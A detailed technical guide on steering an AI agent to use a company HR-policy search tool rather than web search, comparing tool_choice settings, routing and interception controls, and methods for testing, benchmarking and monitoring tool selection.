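Good wording makes the model more likely to choose `policy_search`, but the model can still search the web or answer from memory. A developer who needs more certainty can limit what the model can do, but the limit also applies to questions the developer didn't have in mind. Suppose an employee asks, "Is our parental leave longer than the legal minimum?" The right answer is yes, 120 days compared with 70, and the assistant needs both `policy_search` and web search to find it.

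### The `tool_choice` setting

A request to a model can include a setting that controls whether the model may or must call a tool. Anthropic and OpenAI name it `tool_choice`, and Google has function-calling modes. These are the options that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describe:

| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` or `VALIDATED` |
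| It must call some tool | `any` | `required` | `ANY` |
| It must call one particular tool | `tool` and a name | `function` and a name | `ANY` with one allowed name |
| It may call only some tools | no such option | `allowed_tools` | `allowed_function_names` |
| It can't call any tool | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

Google's modes apply to the functions a developer declares, so the surest way to rule out the built-in Google Search is to leave it out of the request.

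Requiring the model to call a tool prevents it from answering from memory first, but it can still choose `web_search`. Requiring `policy_search` by name ensures that the model calls that tool first, but the model still writes the query and can ignore the result.

The harness should force only the first call and then return to `auto`, because a model that must call a tool in every response can never write its answer. This handles the comparison question well, since the assistant has to search the policies first and can look up the law afterwards. But it also makes the assistant run one unnecessary policy search when the question is about the weather.

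Anthropic forces a tool call by writing the start of the model's response, so the model can't think before it fills in the query. That could matter for a question about paternity leave, where thinking first might lead the model to search for "parental leave" instead.

OpenAI's `allowed_tools` restricts the model to a subset of its tools without removing the other definitions, so the start of the prompt stays the same and the developer keeps the savings from prompt caching. If the harness allows only `policy_search`, the assistant can't bypass it with a web search, but it also can't look up the legal minimum for the comparison question. It has to say so or give the figure from memory, which will be wrong if the law has changed since the model was trained.

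OpenAI has no option that requires one tool while allowing others in the same response. In April 2026, manouchehri asked for one in *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and the company's support account confirmed that it didn't exist. The workaround is to require a tool call of any kind, check whether the response includes the right tool, and force that tool in a second request if it doesn't.

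### Models that reject forced calls

As of November 2026, requests that use `any` or `tool` return an error on six Claude models: Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that thinking is always on for the two 5.1 models and that a forced call would skip it. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse.

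A developer can't get around this by writing the start of the response, at least on Fable 5.2, because Anthropic rejects that too. The change can also break existing harnesses. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one interface to many companies' models, translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`, so a request with `required` that succeeded with Fable 5 fails with Fable 5.1.

Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls but skip thinking when a call is forced. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't list a ban on forced calls among the family's limitations, but tool calling with GPT-6 Astra requires the Responses API. Google still offers `ANY`, but its guide covers models only up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the setting is worth testing first on newer models.

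With the six Claude models, the developer has to use `auto` and explain in the prompt when the tool applies. The harness could add "Use `policy_search` to answer" to the employee's message. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions reliably but gives no figures. Adding the instruction to every message would make the model call the tool when it isn't needed, so the harness would first have to identify which questions are about entitlements.

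### Removing or filtering web search

A developer can stop any model from calling `web_search` by leaving it out of the tool list. This suits an assistant that answers only HR questions. But the model can still answer "70 days" from memory, and it again has no source for the law when asked the comparison question. Removing a coding agent's dedicated `grep` tool achieves little if the agent can still run `grep` in a shell.

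The harness could instead remove web search only for certain questions, but changing the tool list during a conversation can be expensive. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, turning web search on or off discards the cached system prompt and messages, and editing a tool definition discards the cached definitions as well. Changing `tool_choice` discards only the cached messages.

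For some newer Claude models, Anthropic also checks that the text before each thinking block hasn't changed. If the harness edits the tool list during a conversation, the API can reject the next request. The check applies to every API account that uses Fable 5.2, but for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the tools at the start of each conversation, or by using Anthropic's beta feature for adding and removing tools later.

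Limiting web search to approved sites is less drastic. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a request can use either `allowed_domains` or `blocked_domains`, but not both. Administrators can also set such lists for a whole organization.

A list of approved sites does little to prevent the wrong answer to the parental-leave question, because that answer comes from a reliable source. A developer would naturally approve the government's employment-law site, where the assistant finds the figure of 70 days. Blocking the site would exclude this page but would also make the comparison question harder to answer. Domain lists work better when the right documents, such as a software company's product manuals, are on a public website.

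If a developer approves only part of a site, the agent may find a page there but be unable to open it. An entry such as `example.com/manuals` works for web search but never matches in web fetch, the tool that opens pages, because web fetch compares only the domain.

Another setting, `max_uses`, limits the number of web searches. Anthropic counts failed searches towards the limit and returns an error when the model exceeds it. This controls cost, but the model can still find the statutory minimum with a single search.

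### One search tool that does the routing

The developer can replace both tools with a single `search` tool whose code decides where to look, much as JetBrains put several kinds of code search behind one tool. This fits OpenAI's general advice to move work from the model into code where possible. The developer needs a separate web search service, because the code can't route queries to the model provider's built-in tool.

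The code may see only the query, and the model may have left out details needed to route it. If the model shortens the employee's question to `parental leave days`, the code can't tell whether the employee wants the company's rule or the law. A simple rule that sends anything containing "leave" to the HR policies would misroute a question about the legal minimum.

One solution is to add a required parameter, `source`, with the values `company`, `law` and `both`. OpenAI's strict mode ensures the model picks one of these values, but not that it picks the right one. The model is again choosing a source, but now it must do so every time it searches, with the alternatives side by side.

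The code could also search both sources every time and label the results:

```json
{
  "company_policy": [
    { "title": "Parental leave", "effective": "2026-01-01",
      "text": "Every new parent may take 120 days." }
  ],
  "public_web": [
    { "title": "Statutory parental leave",
      "text": "Employers must grant at least 70 days." }
  ]
}
```

This handles the original question and the comparison equally well, as long as the model uses the labels. It costs more, because every policy question also triggers a web search and adds its results to the context. It also sends an outside company employees' questions, including ones about illness or pregnancy that the assistant could have answered internally.

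### Searching before the model runs

The harness can also search the policies itself as soon as the question arrives and put the best passages in the prompt. The model then has the 120-day policy in its context before it chooses a tool. This works with every model, including those that reject forced calls. It resembles Vercel's documentation index, except that the harness supplies the passages themselves. If `web_search` stays available, the assistant can still look up the legal minimum for the comparison question.

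This method depends on the harness writing a good query. The employee's own words are often good enough for the first question, but a follow-up such as "And what about my partner?" contains almost nothing to search for. A small model could use the earlier messages to rewrite it as "parental leave for partners", but this would take extra time and could introduce another error. The developer should also keep `policy_search` on the tool list so the model can search again if the passages don't help.

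Questions about the weather will bring up irrelevant policies, which waste tokens and might distract the model. The harness can drop passages that match poorly, but a strict cutoff will sometimes drop the right policy, especially if the policy is worded differently from the question.

With Claude models that check earlier text, the harness must also keep the passages in the conversation after adding them. Removing them before the next request to save tokens changes an earlier message, and the API may reject the request.

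### Rules that intercept a call or check an answer

A harness can inspect each tool call before running it. For the company assistant, the rule might be:

```python
def check_call(tool_name, tools_already_used):
    if tool_name == "web_search" and "policy_search" not in tools_already_used:
        return ("Web search did not run. Call policy_search first. "
                "You can search the web afterwards if you still need to.")
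    return None  # run the call as normal
```

The harness returns this message to the model as the result of its call. The rule guarantees that no web search runs until the assistant has tried searching the policies, and it still allows both searches for the comparison question. When the assistant goes to the web first, the rule adds an exchange with the model.

The message has to include that web search will be available later, or the model may treat web search as broken and answer from memory. The harness could instead run `policy_search` silently and return its results as web results, but the assistant might then tell the employee that the company's policy came from a website.

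A harness can intercept a search only if it runs the search itself, and it usually sees Anthropic's built-in searches too late to stop them. The exception is when Claude calls web search and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, because Anthropic then returns the response before running the web search. The harness still can't cancel the search by removing the tool, because the next request would fail. A developer who wants to intercept web searches should therefore connect a search service as a custom tool.

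Coding agents are harder to control this way. A rule that blocks `grep` in the shell also has to cover `rg`, `git grep` and Python scripts that read the files. It may also block legitimate uses, such as filtering the output of a test run.

A final check covers cases that interception misses, including answers from memory. Before the employee sees an answer about entitlements, the harness can check whether the trace contains a call to `policy_search` and whether a passage returned by that call contains the number of days. If either is missing, the harness sends the answer back to the model with a specific instruction, such as "Your answer gives 70 days, but no policy passage contains that figure. Search the policies for parental leave."

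This check would wrongly reject a correct answer to the comparison question, because 70 comes from the law, not the policies. The harness could accept a figure from the web if the answer presents it as the legal minimum, but judging that probably requires another model. The harness also needs a limit on how often it sends an answer back, because if an employee asks about jury service and the company has no policy on it, the agent will never find a matching passage.

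### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it guarantees | Where it breaks | The comparison question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first call | A call to `policy_search` | Six Claude models reject it | Works if the harness then returns to `auto` |
| Allowing only `policy_search`, or removing web search | No web search | The model can answer from memory | No source for the law |
| Approved web domains | No search results from other sites | An approved site can have the wrong answer | Works if the model also calls `policy_search` |
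| One routed tool | Code applies the routing rule to every search | The query may not show which source is right | Works if the code searches both |
| Searching before the model runs | A policy search for every question | Follow-up questions make poor queries | Works if web search stays available |
| Intercepting web searches | No web search before a policy search | Built-in search runs outside the harness | Works, sometimes with an extra exchange |
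| Checking the answer | The harness catches answers that fail the check | It can reject correct answers | Needs an exception for legal figures |

For the company assistant, searching before the model runs is probably the best choice. HR policies are short, most questions are about them, and an unnecessary policy search does little harm. This works less well for an assistant with ten specialized collections, because the harness would have to search all of them or guess which one the employee needs. An interception rule is better for an agent that works on long tasks, because many of its searches come up partway through and the harness can't predict them from the user's first message.

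## Testing whether the agent chooses the intended tool

After rewriting the description of `policy_search`, the developer wants to know whether the assistant now searches the policies when it should. One correct answer to the parental-leave question is weak evidence, and a change that fixes this question may break others. The developer needs to run a fixed set of requests, each labeled with the tools it requires, and count the agent's calls to each tool.

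### Requests for the test set

The test set for the company assistant needs four kinds of request:

| What the request needs | Example | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|
| The custom tool | "partner's due in march, how long can i be off?" | `policy_search` |
| Generic search | "my sister's at another firm, how much parental leave does the law give her?" | `web_search` |
| Both | "do we get more sick pay than the law says we have to?" | Both, in either order |
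| Neither | "can you make my leave request to Dana sound friendlier?" | No search |

The requests about the sister and Dana are near misses, which share words with the custom tool's subject but need something else. Agent Skills' *optimizing descriptions*, a guide to testing skills (loadable packages of instructions), considers near misses the most valuable negative cases. It rejects "What's the weather today?" as too easy for a data-analysis skill, but Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* uses a question about the weather in San Francisco as a negative example. One such question is enough to catch a gross fault, while near misses show whether the description distinguishes requests that need the custom tool from similar ones that don't.

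Test requests shouldn't name the tool. "Search the HR policies for parental leave" only tests whether the model can follow an instruction. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* makes a similar distinction. One of its weak tasks is to search the payment logs for a particular event and customer number. In the stronger version, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether anyone else was affected.

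Indirect wording can make an agent much less likely to choose the right tools. He et al. wrote a direct and an indirect request for each set of tools. Claude 4 called exactly the right tools for 84.6% of the direct requests and 44.5% of the indirect ones. Each task needed at least three tools, so the drop is probably smaller when a request needs only one.

Real questions are the best source of wording for test requests. The assistant's logs contain only questions that employees thought it could answer, so the developer should also look at what people email to HR. Someone in HR and a second person should independently decide what each request needs. If they disagree, the request is ambiguous, and the developer can reword it or accept either choice.

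### Which tool paths count as correct

Anthropic treats the list of expected tools as optional and warns against specifying it too tightly, because an agent may have several valid ways to solve a task. For the sick-pay question, the assistant can search the policies or the web first. It may need only one search if the policy itself states the legal minimum. The developer can allow for this by recording what a good run must contain:

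```json
{
  "request": "partner's due in march, how long can i be off?",
  "must_call": ["policy_search"],
  "may_call": ["web_search"],
  "answer_must_include": "120 days"
}
```

With this entry, an agent that finds the policy and then checks the web still passes. The developer should record the extra search as possibly wasteful, but not as a bypass.

A test score can depend more on how strict the scoring rule is than on which model the developer tests. In the same runs on He and colleagues' indirect requests, Claude 3.7 called exactly the right set of tools 13.5% of the time, but its calls included 55.4% of the required tools on average.

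The answer needs a separate score, because an agent can call the right tool and still report 70 days. Repantis and colleagues separate three questions: whether the model saw the right tool, whether it chose that tool, and whether the call ran properly. Adding the answer score gives four columns in the results, and the first column with a failure is usually the place to start debugging.

### Running the requests

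The final test should use the real harness, with the full tool list and the effort setting that employees will get. Anthropic recommends testing with a simple loop of direct calls to the model. Such a loop is quicker for comparing two tool descriptions, but it leaves out whatever the harness adds, such as deferred loading or a starter prompt that recommends a competing tool.

Each request should start in a new session so earlier test questions can't influence later ones. The developer should also run the old and new versions at the same time, so that any change in the live web or the hosted model affects both.

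Anthropic suggests having test agents write out their reasoning and feedback before each call. This helps explain strange tool choices, but writing before each call may also improve the model's performance, so the scored runs should use the production prompt.

*Trigger evals*, from the documentation for the testing tool agent-exam, points out that a single run can miss a skill that triggers nine times out of ten. Agent Skills suggests running each request three times and passing a request that should trigger the skill if it does so in more than half of the runs. This rule can hide some unreliability. If the assistant calls `policy_search` for a request 60% of the time, the request will pass about 65% of the time, and each pass will look the same as one for a request that never fails. The developer should therefore also report the average call rate.

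### Recall, precision and over-triggering

Wang and colleagues, in their study of MCP descriptions, distinguish a missed invocation, in which the model doesn't select the correct tool, from an erroneous selection, in which it selects an incorrect one. Three measures cover both kinds of error for `policy_search`:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{policy requests with a call}}{\text{all policy requests}}$$

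$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{policy requests with a call}}{\text{all requests with a call}}$$

$$\text{over-triggering rate} = \frac{\text{other requests with a call}}{\text{all other requests}}$$

Here "a call" means at least one call to `policy_search` before the answer. An agent that searches the web before the policies still counts as a success, so the developer may want to separately record which tool the agent calls first.

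In an invented example, a developer runs 100 policy requests and 50 web requests twice, once with the old tool description and once with the new one. No other requests lead to a tool call.

| | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Policy requests with a call | 62 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 62% (52–71%) | 88% (80–93%) |
| Web requests with a call | 4 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
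| Over-triggering rate (95% interval) | 8% (3–19%) | 22% (13–35%) |
| Precision | 94% | 89% |

The intervals show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For a measured rate $\hat p$ over $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

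Because both versions received the same requests, the developer can also compare each request with itself, as JetBrains did with its coding tasks. Suppose 58 policy requests led to a call both times and 8 did so neither time. The new description fixed 30 requests and broke 4. McNemar's test looks only at the 34 that changed. If the description made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 4 is

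$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{34}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{34} \approx 0.000006$$

So the gain in recall is almost certainly real. The evidence for more over-triggering is weaker. If the agent's tool choice went from right to wrong on 8 web requests and from wrong to right on 1, the same test gives a $p$ of about 0.04. The developer should also read the 4 policy requests that newly failed, because they may have something in common, such as a topic missing from the new description.

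Precision depends on the mix of requests. Two-thirds of the requests in this test concern policy. If 10% of employees' real requests did, 1,000 requests would lead to 88 correct calls and 198 needless ones, a precision of 31%. With the old description, precision would have been 46%. Recall and the over-triggering rate don't depend on the mix, provided the test's policy requests resemble real policy requests and its other requests resemble real ones too.

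With that mix, the new description would add 26 correct policy searches and 126 needless ones. It could still be worth adopting, because a needless search uses a little time and a few hundred tokens, while a bypass could lead an employee to plan for 50 fewer days of leave than they are entitled to. The developer might decide differently if each search were slow or expensive.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent makes five independent choices and each succeeds 88% of the time, all five succeed about 53% of the time ($0.88^5$). If each succeeds 62% of the time, all five succeed about 9% of the time. Choices about similar questions aren't independent, though. If all five always succeeded or failed together, all five would succeed 88% of the time.

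Repeated runs of one request aren't independent either, so 100 requests with three runs each don't count as 300 requests. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, used the same 120 tasks many times, so they resampled whole tasks when they calculated an interval. A developer can resample whole requests in the same way.

### Improving a description without fitting it to the test

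A developer who edits the description until every test request passes may end up with one that works only for those requests. Agent Skills recommends splitting the requests at random, using about 60% to find problems and 40% to check the result, with the same mix of positive and negative cases in each part. The developer edits the description based only on failures in the first part. If "partner's due in march" fails, the developer should revise the description to cover the general subject of becoming a parent, because adding "due in March" would be overfitting.

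In the guide, the developer then picks the version that scores best on the second part. Five rounds of editing are usually enough. But the best of five scores is partly luck, so the chosen version tends to look better than it is. The final step checks for this by testing that version on 5 to 10 new requests not used during editing.

Microsoft's *SkillOpt* automates a similar process. A second model proposes small edits to a skill, and the system adopts an edit only if it raises the score on a held-out set. An edit can still pass by chance. If 40% of 20 requests are held out, the set has 8 requests, and one extra success raises the score by 12.5 percentage points.

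Anthropic used held-out tests when it improved its internal Slack and Asana tools with Claude's help. The improved tools did better on these tests than even the versions its researchers had written by hand.

Anthropic has also built this kind of testing into skill-creator, a skill for writing and improving other skills. Its instructions, which Claude Directory's *Skill Creator* reproduces, call for 20 realistic test requests, including some where another skill could also apply but this one should be used. Nearly every policy request to the company assistant is like this, because web search can always return something. The instructions also say that Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills and recommend slightly "pushy" descriptions. Such descriptions could cause over-triggering in a model that already responds strongly to instructions, and the near misses would reveal it.

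Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that tuning descriptions this way improved triggering for 5 of 6 public document-creation skills. It doesn't give the size of the improvements or the number of test requests.

Anthropic suggests, as a rough target, that a skill should trigger on 90% of relevant requests, tested on 10 to 20 requests. That sample is too small to estimate the trigger rate precisely. If 9 of 10 requests trigger the skill, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

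According to Agent Skills, an agent may not load a PDF skill in a trigger test if the request is as simple as "read this PDF", because it can do the job with basic tools. Leaving the skill unused does no harm in that case. But a model that knows the law can wrongly treat the parental-leave question as equally easy, so tests for search tools should still include short policy questions that look easy.

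### Finding the cause of a bypass

If recall is low, the developer can look for the cause by testing one change at a time on the same requests, undoing each before making the next. In this table, the agent initially chooses `web_search` for policy questions.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| None: read the tool list that the harness sent | `policy_search` is missing | Permissions, deferred loading or a faulty setup |
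| Remove `web_search` | The agent calls `policy_search` | It recognizes the tool but prefers the other one |
| | The agent answers from memory | It sees no need to search, or the description doesn't seem to cover the question |
| Swap the two names | Calls go to the tool now named `web_search` | A trained habit, or instructions or saved notes that mention the name |
| Reverse the list order | Calls switch to `policy_search` | A preference for a position in the list |
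| Swap the two descriptions | Calls follow the description of web search | The wording of the descriptions |
| Drop the routing rule from the system prompt | The agent bypasses the tool less | The rule is misleading or too narrow |
| | Nothing changes | The model isn't acting on the rule |
| Make `policy_search` return a fixed, correct passage | The agent stops going on to the web | Poor search results |

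The first check is whether the model saw the tool, because the other checks mean little if it didn't. With deferred loading, the developer also has to check whether a lookup happened and what it returned. The last change helps only in traces where the agent calls `policy_search` and then gives up on it.

To do the swaps, the developer has to replace the built-in web search with a custom one, as explained earlier. That replacement could change the agent's choices, so the developer should run the requests again after making it and before swapping anything. If the list has 200 tools, exchanging the positions of the two search tools is a better test than reversing the whole list, because reversing also moves every other tool.

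If the developer reruns only the requests that failed, a change can appear to help when it has no effect. If the agent calls `policy_search` for a request half the time, a request that failed once has an even chance of succeeding on the next run with no change. The developer should therefore run the unchanged version again alongside each altered one. Several causes can also act together, so a swap might change the tool chosen in only a third of the calls. With six comparisons, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will reach $p < 0.05$ by luck. The developer can confirm the apparent cause with a second set of requests.

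Fixed results have to look real. In early runs, Anand and Chattaraj's tools returned obvious placeholders, and the stronger models noticed and stopped working on the task. As a result, these models seemed less successful, and also less prone to picking wrong tools because they made fewer calls. The researchers then switched to plausible invented data. For `policy_search`, the fixed result should have a policy title, an effective date and a passage that reads like the company's own.

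Another way to find a cause is to plant a tool that the agent would call only if it made a particular kind of mistake. Anand and Chattaraj call these canary tools. They added six kinds to a set of 12 ordinary tools for weather, arithmetic, files, search and databases, and tested eight models. The table shows how often models called each kind at least once in tasks that included it.

| What is wrong with the planted tool | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B |
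|---|---|---|
| It makes inflated claims about its power | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| It needs a login that its description doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| It is too narrow, such as weather for one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| It returns stale data, as its description reveals | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| It has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| It requires an input that the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

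Inflated claims in tool descriptions were the only trap that often misled the hosted models. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having "research-grade" power, instead of `convert_units`. The hidden login is a less convincing test because the tool's description didn't mention it, so an agent could reasonably call the tool once if it then switched to another.

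The models differed widely in how often they called planted tools, which on average received 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task and 37.8% of Llama's. A model's price and rank did not reliably predict its susceptibility, since GPT-5.2 was more susceptible than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

During testing, a developer could add a decoy tool named `hr_policy_search_2023` alongside `policy_search`. If the assistant calls the decoy for a question about current leave, it probably isn't using the dates in tool definitions, and a clearer description of `policy_search` may not be enough to fix that. The developer needs to remove the decoy before employees use the assistant.

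### What public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a developer choose a model, but each covers only part of the choice between two search tools. The best known, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (Patil, Mao et al., 2025), checks many calls by comparing their structure with a reference answer, without running the function.

In the current version of the benchmark, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the total score and multi-turn conversations 30%, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. Two groups of simpler calls count for 10% each, and the last 10% is for irrelevance, or recognizing that no available function fits. The highest score listed in October 2026 was 77.5, recorded in April, so newer models may do better. A model can raise its total by remembering more or filling in arguments better, without choosing tools any better. Repantis and colleagues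 point out that the benchmark often offers only a few candidate functions per request.

MetaTool tests tool choice more directly. Its 21,127 requests test whether a model correctly identifies when it needs a tool and which one to pick, including among similar tools. But it scores a single decision, so it can't show whether an agent would stop using `policy_search` after an empty result.

Newer benchmarks use MCP tools and add distractors, which are plausible tools that the task doesn't need. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) puts the correct tools in a list of 20 or 30 and compares the agent's calls with a reference solution. It usually checks parameters as well as tool names. This comparison measures tool selection directly, but an agent that reaches the same result with another tool gets no credit.

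In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and graded only the final answer, however the agent found the information. They wrote 1,000 tasks for 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers. The agent gets an average of 15 tools per task and needs about 4 of them, and the request never names a tool. To grade an answer, they split the correct answer into separate claims, and an AI judge gives the agent full, half or no credit for each one. The agent passes if its average credit is at least 75%.

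An automated diagnosis assigns one main cause to each failed task. Across 20 models and about 6,900 failures, that cause was calling the wrong tool in 9.0% of cases and not calling a tool in 10.5%. Malformed calls and failed recovery from errors accounted for another 17%. The remaining 63% were failures of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or misreading the results.

| Model | Tasks passed | Failures from a wrong tool | Failures from no tool call |
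|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 6.6% | 40.1% |

These percentages are shares of failures, so Opus 4.7's 1.7% is about 4 of the 1,000 tasks. A developer should measure skipped searches and wrong searches separately, because models with similar pass rates can fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed almost the same number of tasks, but Opus more often called no tool and Gemini more often called the wrong one.

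Scores have risen since then. On the leaderboard of Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Their margins of error overlap. The leaderboard doesn't yet list Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model.

None of these benchmarks isolates the company assistant's problem, in which a private collection has the right answer and the web has a plausible wrong one. In *MCP-Atlas*, an agent that used generic search and got the right answer would pass. A high score is a good sign that a model can handle many tools, but it doesn't show which of two search tools the model will choose.

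### Testing against tools that don't exist yet

A benchmark result applies to a particular list of tools, and outside suppliers can add tools at any time. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, developed a method for estimating how well an agent would cope. Their main experiments work like this:

1. A search step picks 10 candidates from a pool of about 300 tools, and the model under test chooses one.
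2. Another model invents five new tools for the pool. Their names and descriptions can include markers such as `[official]` or `v2`, but nothing behind them works.
3. The inventing model learns which tool the model under test chose and replaces its five tools with new ones. This goes on for ten rounds.
4. The trial counts as a success only if the model under test chose a suitable tool in every round.

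Clopper-Pearson bounds, calculated after 1,000 trials, give 95% confidence limits on how often a model chooses a suitable tool. Without invented tools, the four open models had lower bounds of 69% to 75%. With invented tools designed to look more authoritative, the upper bound fell to about 20%. In one example, the model chose a fake tool named `TimeBridge Pro [official]` over a real booking tool in 9 of 10 rounds.

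The fall from about 70% to 20% exaggerates the effect on a single choice, because the first figure is for one choice and the second is for ten in a row. A model that chose correctly 85% of the time in each of ten independent rounds would also get all ten right in only 20% of trials. The drop was still large after one round, when Llama 3.1 8B had an upper bound of 50%, compared with a measured accuracy of 77% without the invented tools.

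Always including a suitable tool among the ten candidates raised the ten-round bound only to 43%. The search step therefore caused part of the problem, but the model often chose a fake tool even when a suitable one was available. The five defenses the researchers tried helped somewhat, but none raised the bound above 50% for the two hardest kinds of fake tools.

These models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The setting is also harsher than the company assistant's, because the company chooses which tools to connect. The results matter more for an agent that gets its tools from an open registry, where anyone can publish a tool description.

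A developer can use the same kind of bound on an ordinary test. If the assistant calls `policy_search` for 88 of 100 policy requests, the true rate is at least about 81%, with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to similar requests with the same tool list.

### Monitoring after release

Once employees use the assistant, the simplest thing to monitor is each tool's share of searches. If `policy_search` falls from 60% of searches to 35% in a week, something has probably changed, but the drop alone doesn't show what; employees might be asking more about the news, for example. It helps to split the figures by subject, using a small model to sort requests into rough groups. The developer should also count policy questions answered without a search, because they don't appear in any tool's share.

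Anthropic lists users turning on a skill by hand as a sign that it triggers too rarely. In the company assistant, the equivalent sign for the retrieval tool would be an employee replying, "Can you check our own policy?"

Someone also has to read traces. A random sample lets the developer estimate how often bypasses happen. If 5% of conversations contain one, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If the rate is 1%, the sample will include none about 37% of the time. The developer can find rarer problems by also reading every trace in which a web search follows a policy search, but those traces shouldn't count towards the estimate. Questions to HR can concern illness or pregnancy, so names should be removed before reviewers read them.

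Reading traces can reveal faults that no one thought to test for. After launching Claude's web search tool, Anthropic found that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Counting calls per tool would not have revealed this. Anthropic fixed the problem by improving the tool's description.

The full test set should be rerun whenever the model, the harness or the tool list changes. A new model may choose tools differently, and the agent may call a new tool when it should call `policy_search`. A change in the harness can matter as much as either. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge in *MCP-Atlas*, added retries after temporary tool errors and raised the limit on tool calls. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored 69.8%, up from 62.3%.

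Anthropic suggests running such tests after model updates and connecting them to a CI system, which tests each change automatically. With 150 requests and three runs each, a full test takes 450 runs. The developer could run 20 of the requests after every small edit and all of them before a release. It's best to set limits beforehand, such as at least 85% recall and at most 15% over-triggering. The new description in the worked example would meet the first limit but not the second, so the developer would have to revise it before release.
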